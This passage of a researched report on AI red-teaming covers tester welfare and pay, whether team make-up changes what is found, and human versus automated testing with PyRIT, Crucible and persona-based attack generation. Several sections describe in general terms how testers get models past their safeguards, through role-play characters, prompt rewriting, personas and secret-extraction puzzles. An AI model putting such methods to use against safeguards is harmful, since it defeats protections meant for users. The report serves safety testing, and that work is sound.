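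The volunteers at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023 were a much broader group, including industry red teamers, security consultants, specialists in various fields and doctoral students in computer science. The organisers removed technical barriers so that people who couldn't program, including children, could take part. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes one tester at the event who got "more interesting results" by drawing on personal experience.

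Gillespie and colleagues treat the event as evidence that an organiser can bring together a wider range of people than most companies have on their red teams. But it was a hacking conference, and people who attend one aren't necessarily exposed to the harms. Gillespie and colleagues describe who came but not what the attendees found. They add that nobody knows how many of the faults red teams discover get fixed. At a public event, organisers have to negotiate access with the companies, which can then ignore the results.

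Companies have long since replaced the models of 2023, but the event's main limitation would also apply to one held today. Singh and colleagues point out that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still under development. They see public education as a separate benefit. Two thousand people who have watched chatbots fail may use them more carefully, even if the developers learn nothing new, and a company could fairly call that a public service, though not public oversight.

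### The strain on testers

All red teamers who look for harmful content face some of the strain that the Korean participants felt. Unlike social media moderators, who look at disturbing material that other people have made, red teamers have to help produce it. To test whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to learn the coded language of white supremacists and write as one. The tester then documents the result and starts again.

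Pendse and colleagues argue that this active part carries its own risks. Some of their evidence comes from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when she communicated only in text, which is closer to testing a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues also cite red teamers who reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. But Anthropic's early crowdworkers felt positive about the task, so the risk probably depends a lot on the material and the person.

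Red teams could borrow ways of coping from other professions. Actors who play violent characters have routines for leaving the role behind, and a tester might do the same by using a separate username and computer profile for attacks. Therapists' managers can vary caseloads so that no therapist sees only the worst cases. War photographers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Pendse and colleagues propose these measures by analogy, so a company that adopted them would still need to check whether they helped its testers.

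Confidentiality agreements make it harder for testers to get support. Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements usually cover the flaws testers find but may not cover how the work made them feel. If so, testers from different companies could discuss those feelings with each other, though few contractors would want to rely on that reading without asking a lawyer.

Managers may also assign the worst work unfairly. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red teamers consistently said that their employers didn't acknowledge the psychological toll. One described a team that tested for pornographic content and was mostly men at first. Men who were uncomfortable left or moved to other work, and managers replaced them with women until women did all the testing. This is one person's account of one team, but it shows how a good argument for including affected people could lead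 to unfair treatment, since a manager who believes that women recognise sexual abuse best has a reason to give them all of it to read. Gillespie and colleagues worry similarly about companies that rely on their few minority employees to make a product fair to everyone.

### Warnings, pay and the freedom to stop

A company that wants testers from a particular group may look for them on a crowdwork marketplace, where workers have less protection than employees. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks for such marketplaces. All had handled sensitive content, and nine had asked workers to write adversarial prompts.

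The designers' warnings to workers varied widely. Some named the hate speech workers would see and explained why it might upset them. Others added a keyword such as "toxicity" or thought the task description was warning enough. One designer assumed that regular internet users had already seen such content. Another heard from a worker who said the task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. A designer at a company with rules on warnings said nobody would face consequences for breaking them.

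One designer chose not to filter for workers who had agreed to sensitive tasks, because they wanted people who would still react strongly. People whom the material still hurts may be the best judges of it, but they are also most at risk from reading it. The Korean researchers faced the same problem in their screening.

In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three marketplace employees how warnings should work. The workers wanted specific warnings and the freedom to stop. One had found part of a task very stressful but felt they "had no option than to complete it". Several designers feared that a detailed warning would put people off. A marketplace employee suggested stating the odds of seeing a certain kind of content, such as 1 in 100, which might reassure some workers and warn others.

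One worker earned $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and four proposed rates of $30 to $50. Some designers were willing to pay more, but one worried that extra money would tempt people into work that would hurt them. That worry is reasonable, though low pay doesn't protect anyone who needs the money. Several workers asked for partial payment when they abandon a task because of its content, which would make it easier to leave. The Korean researchers promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end.

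Both studies by Qian and colleagues are small and cover labelling and moderation as well as red teaming. They can't measure how common bad practice is, but they show that workers' protection often depends on who writes the task.

### Cost, secrecy, distress and token participation

The Korean researchers paid their participants only $760 in total, but they also had to recruit and screen them, and have people with counselling training watch for distress during 40 to 50 hours of sessions. This work covered one stereotype in one country, and a chatbot that people use worldwide could harm hundreds of groups. Supporters can reply that a company should start with the groups most at risk, as in the process that Schwartz and colleagues cite. The hospital could begin with patients whose complaints show that staff often disbelieve them. Having software imitate members of a group would be cheaper still,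 if the simulated personas could find the same faults.

Secrecy is a problem mainly before release, when a company fears that testers will leak a model's weaknesses. The Korean participants attacked publicly available chatbots, so they needed no special access. But if testing waits until release, users may encounter the faults first. A company could ask affected people early on which harms to look for, since they can answer without seeing the model. A few of them could then test it under a confidentiality agreement, although the public would have less reason to trust results that the testers weren't free to discuss.

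The possibility of distress is a strong reason for screening, warnings and time limits, but Kim and colleagues didn't test which of their safeguards worked. They also suggest giving testers credit for finding good replies, so that being insulted by the machine isn't the only way to succeed. A company could reduce the exposure further by having affected people choose the harms and judge a sample of replies while others write the attacks. It might lose some findings that way, since several Korean participants said they had used their own unease at a reply to decide what to ask next.

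The charge of tokenism is harder to answer. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. A company could pay 20 people to relive their humiliations and then change nothing. It could avoid this by letting them help decide which harms to list, telling them what it had changed and explaining any changes it refused to make.

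Even then, 20 volunteers can't speak for everyone who attended a regional university. In the Korean study, people who were happier with their university tended to become less distressed, so members of the same group may well disagree about how much a reply matters. If one sickle cell patient objects to the word "opioids" and another thinks it will get him treated faster, the hospital's staff still have to decide whose view to follow.

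## Whether the make-up of a team changes what it finds

The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), a 2024 risk management guide from the US government's standards institute, NIST, states that the quality of a red team's results "is related to the background and expertise" of the team. It recommends people from varied disciplines and demographic groups who know the field and society in which the system will operate.

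NIST also suggests combining experts with the public. A developer with too few specialists could have them revise or check prompts that ordinary users write. The hospital, for instance, could ask 50 patients to write questions for its health assistant and have one pharmacist turn the most promising ones into harder tests.

NIST cites no source for its statement about quality. The nearest red-teaming research it links to, on the next page, is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which surveys past exercises that differed in staff, budget and aims. A later NIST document, AI 700-2, lists the profile among its references, but that adds no evidence for the claim.

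### Number, variety and severity

"Quality" could mean finding more faults, more kinds of fault or more serious faults, and a team can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Some practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stressed covering many risks with varied attacks, while another cared about efficiency because every query to a model costs money.

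The measures can give different results. Suppose a generalist tests the health assistant for a week and finds 40 faults, and the hospital can afford one more week of testing. It could hire a second generalist or a pharmacist.

| Second tester | Faults found | Repeats of the first tester's faults | New faults | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 40 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| Pharmacist | 15 | 3 | 12 | 52 |

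The pharmacist tells the hospital about 12 faults it didn't know of, and the second generalist only 8, although the generalist finds more than twice as many faults in total. A manager who compared only the totals would therefore prefer the generalist. The result depends on how many of the faults are repeats. If 8 of the pharmacist's 15 were, she would add only 7, and the second generalist would be the better choice.

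The overlap can also mislead a hospital about how many faults remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. For the two generalists, the same method gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32, or 50 faults, so the hospital might think that only two are left. For the generalist and the pharmacist, it gives 40 × 15 ÷ 3, or 200. The estimates conflict because the method wrongly assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Two similar testers who keep finding the same faults may have found nearly everything that people like them can find and still have missed many other faults.

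The number of kinds of fault each tester adds depends on how the hospital defines a kind. The second generalist's eight new faults might all be ways to obtain another patient's address, and the pharmacist's 12 might all be wrong doses, each for a different drug. Each tester would then have added one kind, but the pharmacist would have added 12 if the hospital counted each drug separately.

Severity is even harder to compare, because the judge's background affects the score. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that judging harm inconsistently makes red-teaming results difficult to compare. A pharmacist who rates her own findings may consider a wrong dose worse than a leaked address, and a security engineer may disagree. If the hospital replaces one with the other, it changes both how problems are looked for and how they are rated, so a rise in "severe" findings might come from either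 change.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the results of Anthropic's early crowdworker project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The 324 workers, all in the United States, made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with various safety measures. In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with a chatbot, chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks.

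Those models are now outdated, so the success rate is a poor guide to current products. Even then, the largest models trained on human feedback resisted attack better than smaller ones with the same training. The findings about the workers may be less dated.

About 50 workers made some 80 per cent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. When a company advertises hundreds of testers, most of its findings may therefore come from a few dozen of them.

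Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were particularly good at red teaming and others were not. They estimated each person's effectiveness from how harmful the chatbot's worst replies were, as scored by another model. This supports the idea that it matters who does the testing, but it doesn't show that occupation or background made the difference, because the researchers collected the data anonymously and couldn't link demographic details to results.

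Only 115 workers completed the demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, 60 were women and nearly two thirds had a college degree. Nobody recorded the best attackers' occupations, so a company couldn't use the results to decide whether to hire nurses, teachers or former hackers.

The pay may have encouraged quantity over variety. Most workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term that began with a given letter and referred to a given group. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker could make 520 attacks from this one template.

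A large number of testers also missed some kinds of attack. The models' training data included some computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got a model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the released attacks did not include this type.

A few employees found a kind of fault that was missing from the crowd's tens of thousands of attempts, which suggests that a team's make-up may affect what it finds. But the employees knew the models well, and the researchers don't report how long the employees spent or which faults they missed that the crowd found. Ganguli and colleagues thought the crowd might have produced attacks involving code if more subject specialists had been shown the task, or if the instructions had mentioned code.

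The researchers then asked three people to review each of 1,000 attacks. On the five-point scale, agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating, so even the number of successful attacks depended considerably on who rated them.

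Some attacks were beyond the judges' knowledge. The researchers didn't know whether a worker who asked how to make methamphetamine knew enough chemistry to tell if the answer would work. Similarly, Schwartz and colleagues argue that machine learning staff struggle to turn real-world concepts into definitions that a test can use.

### Matching testers to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a controlled test of composition. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company's model and tried to make it break its content rules. Software varied their instructions, including which rule to attack, how aggressively to behave and which group to target.

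Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If a conversation concerned hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both, the researchers normally chose raters from that group. They also gave some conversations to outsiders to measure the effect of this matching. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks, and outsiders made the other half.

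The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Measure | Group members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who thought the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who thought it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
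| Attackers who made it break the rule they were assigned | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Group members were clearly more likely than outsiders to see hate speech. The gap for stereotypes was small and could easily be due to chance. The study found no significant advantage for members in attacks, and outsiders did slightly better at breaking the assigned rule. The result for breaking any rule (p = 0.10) doesn't rule out a real advantage for members, but showing one would take better evidence.

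The paper's figures for the two rules combined are inconsistent. Its table lists rates of 45 per cent for members and 39 per cent for outsiders, but its text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, which would more than double the gap. Even the 39 per cent is odd, because outsiders' rate was 41 per cent on each rule separately, and an average of the two can't be lower than that. The hate speech result is therefore safer to quote.

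Only 17 per cent of the relevant conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so some of the gap could reflect differences in the conversations each group read.

People who flag more remarks as hateful aren't necessarily better judges, and nobody can look up the right answer to check. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people's judgements of offence against their own group are more legitimate because they have experienced such offence. That is a reasonable basis for giving those judgements extra weight, but doing so is partly a moral choice about whose reaction should count.

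The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members more often objected when the model mentioned their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the model did not challenge it, and more willing to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer. Replacing all the outsiders with members might therefore lose some objections and gain others.

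When two raters' scores were at least two points apart, a third rater read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. One disagreement was about a story in which two Asian girls overcome discrimination. One rater argued that the story encouraged people to stand up to prejudice rather than promoting it. The researchers kept all three ratings and explanations. A company that did the same could see why raters disagreed about a reply, which it could not learn from an average score.

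These results are relevant to the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, which included no outsiders. *STAR* suggests that members of a group may be more useful for judging replies than for provoking them, which would be a reason to have others carry out the attacks.

However, the attackers in *STAR* may have had less chance to use what they knew. Software assigned their target and rule, whereas the Korean graduates could draw on their own lives. All of *STAR*'s participants lived in the United States and tested only in English. "Asian" and "Hispanic" also cover people with very different experiences, so belonging to one of these groups implies much less specific knowledge than the Korean graduates had.

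### What different groups of testers leave out

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the 2023 DEF CON volunteers and real users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and the researchers named each group. The table gives the share of each sample that fell into six of the groups.

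| Subject | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON volunteers | *STAR* testers | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Account passwords and security, stories | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
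| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Nearly a third of the users' complaints involved requests for advice and recommendations, but only 88 of the 11,626 sampled red-team conversations (under 1%) did. Even a very large exercise can evidently miss much of what bothers ordinary users.

The groups had different instructions and tested different models, so the differences in their results may not come only from who the testers were, though hackers might well think of passwords first. *STAR*'s testers concentrated on race and gender because the researchers told many of them to, and they couldn't upload files, which would limit tests of image analysis. The researchers also warn that differences in writing style may have affected the sorting.

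The complaints aren't a perfect standard either. A user may complain about a dull restaurant recommendation but never notice that the assistant has leaked his address. A hospital that tested only what patients complained about would miss attacks that succeed because patients don't see them.

### Clinicians and technical staff

A clinical exercise offers examples more relevant to the hospital, though it did not compare teams. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals to test ChatGPT on realistic tasks such as planning treatment, summarising notes and writing to patients.

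The exercise produced 376 different prompts. The researchers collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 with and without internet access, and later GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 answers. They judged 303 of them, or 20.1 per cent, inappropriate. About half of these contained factual errors or invented information, a third showed bias, and smaller numbers had safety or privacy problems.

All these models are old, so the failure rate may not describe today's chatbots. The results also don't show whether mixing clinicians and engineers helped, because they cover all 80 participants together. The engineers might have found many of the 303 faults without the clinicians, or only a few.

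The individual faults are more informative because only some required medical knowledge to recognise. When asked for the due date of a pregnant patient whose last period began on 1 September, GPT-3.5 gave 30 November. Any tester who knows that pregnancy lasts about nine months would see the mistake.

Another prompt concerned a woman with chest pain. The user asked whether she might be having a type of heart attack that produces a characteristic pattern on a heart trace, even though her trace didn't show it. GPT-4 with internet access answered no. A medically trained reviewer pointed out that the pattern can take hours to appear, so a later trace might reveal the heart attack. An engineer would probably have accepted the answer because it sounds true by definition.

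In a third case, the model cited three real medical papers for its advice on pain, but none of them supported it. An engineer could have discovered this by reading the papers, but a doctor would have done it faster. Expertise can save time even where it isn't essential. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers tended to be subtle and slow to verify.

Combining technical and medical skills could also help. When the participants changed only a patient's race, name or gender, the models sometimes changed their advice. The advice for white patients stressed empathy in counselling, while the advice for Black patients stressed careful documentation in case of legal trouble. An engineer might suggest rerunning a prompt with one detail changed, and a clinician could judge which changes in the answer would affect care.

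Other researchers make stronger claims about mixed teams. Kim and colleagues state that medical professionals in earlier research found critical clinical risks that technical teams had missed. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, states that a mix of specialists makes the search for invented facts more comprehensive. Both claims are plausible, and the chest pain example fits them, but the results of Chang and colleagues can't confirm either.

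For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer version didn't. So if a team of doctors tested one version and a team of engineers tested another, a difference in their totals could come from the model rather than from who was on the team.

### Hand-picked experts and crowds

Companies often give experts more time and better access than they give crowds, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some exercises relied on experts the organisers selected, some on crowdworkers or people at a public event, and some on language models.

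The crowds worked under time limits and could use the models only through a programming interface. They typically focused on risks where attacks succeeded easily, so more complex risks may not have been tested at all. The experts usually had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes received a model without its safeguards. They chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

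Feffer and colleagues attribute these differences to both who was selected and what resources they had, but the exercises can't separate the two. If the hospital gave a pharmacist two weeks with an unrestricted assistant and patients 45 minutes with the public version, it could hardly credit her better results to her degree alone. Some of the patients might have found the methotrexate timetable if given two weeks.

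Hand-picking experts introduces its own bias, because somebody has to choose their fields. A developer worried about biological weapons will recruit biologists, who will mostly report biological risks. Its managers may then conclude that biology is the main danger and hire more biologists. A crowd is less prone to this problem, but its members may all choose the same easy target, especially if they're paid by the task.

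The organisers' reports make it hard to judge whether crowds or teams of experts give better value. The organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. They usually disclosed costs, such as hourly pay, for crowds but not for teams of experts. An outsider therefore can't work out what it cost to find each new fault, which the hospital would want to know before choosing between 50 patients and one pharmacist.

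Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer, such as why they included or excluded particular people, how many testers came from outside the company, what each person knew and which blind spots the team might have. The answers would help readers interpret a single exercise, and compare several if the organisers also reported the testers' time and access.

The survey therefore supports the claim that different teams, working under different conditions, look for different things, which is a weaker claim than NIST's. It remains unclear how much of the difference comes from their members' backgrounds.

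### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare whole corporate red teams of different composition on the same product, or to compare experts directly with novices on recent models. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, in which the expected expertise ranged from none to a professional licence. But their experiments varied the instructions and held expertise fixed, so they can't show what difference expertise makes.

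A convincing comparison would be expensive because individual testers vary so much. If one mixed team beat one team of security engineers, the reason might be a single gifted tester, like the most effective of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Testing with ten five-person teams of each type for a week would take 100 person-weeks, or about two years of one person's work. The company would then have to pay people to identify duplicate findings and judge their severity.

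The answer might also apply only to one kind of product. A mixed team could do much better on the health assistant but no better on a tool that checks spreadsheets. As developers fix the faults that generalists find easily, specialists might become more valuable even if their skills stay the same. The published results on models from 2022 to 2024 can't show whether this has happened.

Companies could learn something more easily from their own records. Microsoft's team, for example, could note who found each fault, how long they spent on the product and whether anyone else reported the same thing. It could then remove one person's findings and see which faults no one else had reported. If removing the psychologist's findings lost no serious faults across 20 suitable products, the company would have reason to doubt that she was adding much as a tester. If it lost several dangerous faults, the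 company would have evidence for keeping her, though a colleague given her hours might have found some of them too.

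## Whether people find more than tools do

A company that thinks its testers' backgrounds matter still has to decide how much to spend on people and how much on software. Suppose the hospital can afford either a pharmacist or a more powerful testing program for its health assistant. The argument for the pharmacist is that a team whose skills and knowledge suit the product finds more of the faults that matter, even with ordinary tools, than an ordinary team with better tools.

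### The strong claim and a weaker one

Nearly everyone would expect a better team with better tools to do best, and an ordinary team with ordinary tools to do worst. The claim is about the other two combinations, a better team with ordinary tools and an ordinary team with better tools, so a study must vary both the team and the tools to test it properly.

The claim that red teams still need people is weaker and much more common. It rules out a red team with no people, which few companies propose. The hospital could accept this claim and still buy the program, since a security engineer already on its staff could run it.

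Microsoft's staff argue that people are necessary, which is a weaker claim than that people find more than tools do. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people have to supply expertise and judgement that software lacks. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that his team's work "requires human expertise more than ever", although the team had built a testing tool. Press coverage made the point sound stronger. SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job* reported that human involvement "remains irreplaceable in addressing nuanced risks". But even if a company can't replace its testers, it may gain more from new software than from another tester.

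The strong claim seems to have no prominent defender. Johnston (2025), in *Why Most GenAI Red Teaming Misses the Real Threats*, comes close when he writes that effective red teaming "depends on deep threat expertise". But he wants companies to combine knowledge of machine learning with data from real attacks, which is partly a matter of tools. He is also a content marketer at Alice, an AI safety company, so the article isn't independent evidence.

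### What PyRIT does

Microsoft's tool, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), is free for anyone to use. It generates variants of a prompt, sends them to an AI system and scores the replies. The hospital could use it to look for the dangerous methotrexate timetable.

1. A tester writes a starting question, such as a request for a simpler timetable, and tells the program what would count as a failure.
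2. Components called converters rewrite the question. They might translate it or put it in the mouth of a fictional character. Twenty wordings in five languages make 100 versions.
3. The program sends each version to the assistant. If it sends each one ten times, it collects 1,000 replies. It can also hold longer conversations, in which another language model writes the next message after reading the assistant's last reply.
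4. A scorer marks each reply as a pass or a fail, gives it a grade on a scale or puts it in a category. The scorer may be a language model, a commercial content filter or a rule that the tester has written.

The program can do all this overnight, while a person who took two minutes over each reply would need more than 33 hours. But a general scorer that checks for violent or sexual content would pass a polite, well-organised dosing timetable that could kill the patient. If a pharmacist adds a rule that fails any reply listing methotrexate more than once a week, the program can apply it to every reply, but it is then hard to say whether she or the tool found the fault.

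PyRIT also requires technical skill. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) observe that its users must write code, know which attacks suit which system, and choose and combine the converters. Dheekonda knows the tool well, since he helped write Microsoft's paper on red teaming 100 products. But he and his co-authors now work for Dreadnode, which makes a rival product, so they have a reason to stress PyRIT's difficulty.

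### Repeated attempts and ideas that nobody has

The main strength of such tools is repetition. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a fault, the chance of finding it is about 10 per cent after ten attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 95 per cent after 300. A program can easily ask the same question 300 times, which few people would do.

Repeating known attacks won't reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers wouldn't have thought to ask for harmful programs just because they could send the same attacks faster.

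The chance of finding a fault is therefore the chance that the team tries the right kind of attack, multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt then succeeds. Suppose the hospital's engineers have a 10 per cent chance of thinking of the timetable question, and a team with a pharmacist has an 80 per cent chance. The engineers' tool makes 10,000 attempts at each idea. The table compares them with the pharmacist's team when it makes ten attempts and when it makes 300. The inputs are invented for illustration.

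| How often the attack succeeds | Engineers, 10,000 attempts | Team with pharmacist, 10 attempts | Team with pharmacist, 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 time in 100 | 10% | 8% | 76% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 6% | 0.1% | 2% |

The better team wins easily when a fault appears often but loses when the fault is very rare. For a fault that appears once in 100 attempts, the result depends on whether the team has even a basic tool. The strong claim can therefore be true of one fault and false of another in the same product. The claim is most plausible for faults that an ordinary team would never look for and that appear quickly once someone looks for them.

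A rate of "1 in 100" can also mean two different things. The assistant might give the dangerous timetable to any patient once in 100 tries, or it might give it every time to one patient in 100, perhaps because of how that patient's record lists her drugs. In the second case, a tool that repeats the question 300 times with the same made-up record will probably find nothing. To find the failure, the tool has to vary the record, and someone has to realise that the record matters.

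The calculation also assumes that only people think of attacks, but software can suggest them too. An engineer who asked a language model how the assistant might harm someone with arthritis could well get a warning about taking methotrexate daily. If a tool raised the engineers' chance of trying the right question from 10 to 70 per cent, most of the pharmacist's advantage would disappear. She would still be useful for judging the assistant's replies.

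### Manual and automated attempts at the same puzzles

The largest comparison of people working by hand with people using automation comes from Crucible, a free practice site that Dreadnode built. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical puzzle, the user had to get a chatbot to reveal a secret it had been instructed to protect. The site had also hosted competitions, including one at the Black Hat security conference in 2024.

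Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send their messages. Those who used automation solved 69.5 per cent of the puzzles they tried, against 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand. The group using automation did better on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though only one or two people solved some of these with automation.

Each percentage is the share of user-puzzle pairs that were solved. A user who tried five puzzles accounted for five pairs, and a pair counted as solved if any attempt worked. The headline figure for automation covers 347 pairs, and in 187 of them the user had also worked by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for purely automated ones.

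This way of counting rewards persistence. Only about 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 2 per cent chance, someone who stopped after eight would have a 15 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, while someone who made 100 would have an 87 per cent chance. Persistence is a real advantage of automation, because a company wants to find the fault and doesn't much mind how many messages it takes, but solving more puzzles this way doesn't show that the programs had better ideas.

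Part of the advantage may also come from how the researchers identified automation. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. They then sorted the less obvious cases with statistical software and two language models, and the number of requests was the strongest clue. A visitor who typed three messages and lost interest therefore counted as a manual tester who had failed. There were probably many such visitors, since the median user sent only 18 messages in total.

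Users also chose their own method, which is a more serious problem for the debate about people and tools. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot can code, and is probably more experienced and determined than the average visitor. Such users might also have solved more puzzles by hand, so some of the "automation advantage" may come from the users rather than their tools. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to a method could separate the two effects.

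Puzzle difficulty also affected whether people used automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. This may explain why successful manual users were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for those who used automation. The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, but 11.6 divided by 1.5 is 7.7.

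Some of the other figures are inconsistent too. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts for each of 868 automated sessions, or about 410,000 in total, which is nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains. It gives 5.2 per cent as the share of users who used automation in one place and as the share of attacks that did in another, but the number fits the share of user and puzzle pairs. These errors don't affect the two main success rates, which agree with the breakdown into mixed and purely automated efforts, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

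All seven researchers worked for Dreadnode, which develops automated testing software and would benefit if companies believed in it. They still recommended having people devise promising attacks and then using software to try many variations.

The puzzles also suit automation because each one specified what to look for, and the site could check automatically whether users had found it. The health assistant's testers have to realise for themselves that a weekly drug could appear in a daily timetable, and then recognise the danger when it does. The Crucible results are good evidence that automation helps people reach a goal that somebody has already defined, but they provide almost no evidence about who is better at defining the goals.

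### AI agents as testers

Dreadnode's newer product automates more of the tester's work. The user describes a goal in plain language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes a report. Dheekonda and colleagues report that the agent can use more than 45 kinds of attack, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers. In a test on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025, about 85 per cent of its attacks succeeded, and nobody had to write code. The company says such agents cut the work from weeks to hours.

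These are a vendor's results for its own product on one model. They suggest that the agent can get past that model's safeguards, but a success rate doesn't show which faults a good human team would have found and the agent missed. People also still set the goals, so if the hospital told the agent to look for leaks of patients' records, it might find several and never ask about arthritis.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says a basic limit of automated frameworks is that they can't determine for their users which kinds of failure to test for. It adds that people often disagree about what counts as a harm. At one public event, judges worked all weekend to evaluate every submitted report by hand. If an agent produced ten times as many reports, such judges would have ten times as much to read unless software did some of the judging.

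CSET's first point may be less true of agents than of older tools, since an agent can propose goals when asked. Agents are also improving fast at some kinds of attack, as GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's hacking challenges show, so results from 2024 or 2025 probably understate what current tools can do. But a hacking challenge, like a Crucible puzzle, has a definite solution that a computer can check. Rapid progress on such challenges is weaker evidence that agents will notice that a patient who has given away her dog may be considering suicide.

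Agents could also change which people are worth hiring. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* argues that when one operator can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, companies will have to rethink staffing plans that assume quarterly or annual tests. It predicts that people will spend less time putting attacks together and more time on the decisions that come before and after.

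If so, better tools could make a varied team more valuable. A pharmacist who can't program could do little with PyRIT on her own. With an agent, she could describe the timetable problem in a sentence and have 1,000 replies to read a few hours later. The hospital would then need fewer people to write testing code, and could spend some of the savings on people who know about medicines, languages or distress. Attackers can use such agents too, as Dheekonda acknowledged to Help Net Security.

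*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* is only one account of such an agent, and its purpose is partly commercial. Researchers without a product to sell tend to recommend a similar division of labour, though for different reasons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) favours automation under strategic human oversight because manual testing takes skilled staff, planning and a lot of time. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) focuses more on testers, warning that badly designed automation could give them fewer chances to develop and use their expertise. It compares the push to automate red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation.

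### Simulated people

If a tool keeps trying the same kinds of attack, its developers could have it imitate different kinds of people. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, tested this idea in *PersonaTeaming*. They started with RainbowPlus, an existing program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests to make them more effective, and told the model to write as a particular person, or persona.

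The researchers wrote four personas themselves. Two were experts with a motive for causing trouble, a political strategist and a historical revisionist. The other two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other versions of the test, software generated an expert or ordinary user to suit each request. They ran every version on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, starting with up to 150 requests from a standard collection.

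The table gives the averages across the six models. The last column measures how little the prompts repeat each other's words, so a higher number means more variety.

| Persona | Successful attacks | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
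| Experts invented by software | 22.3% | 0.632 |
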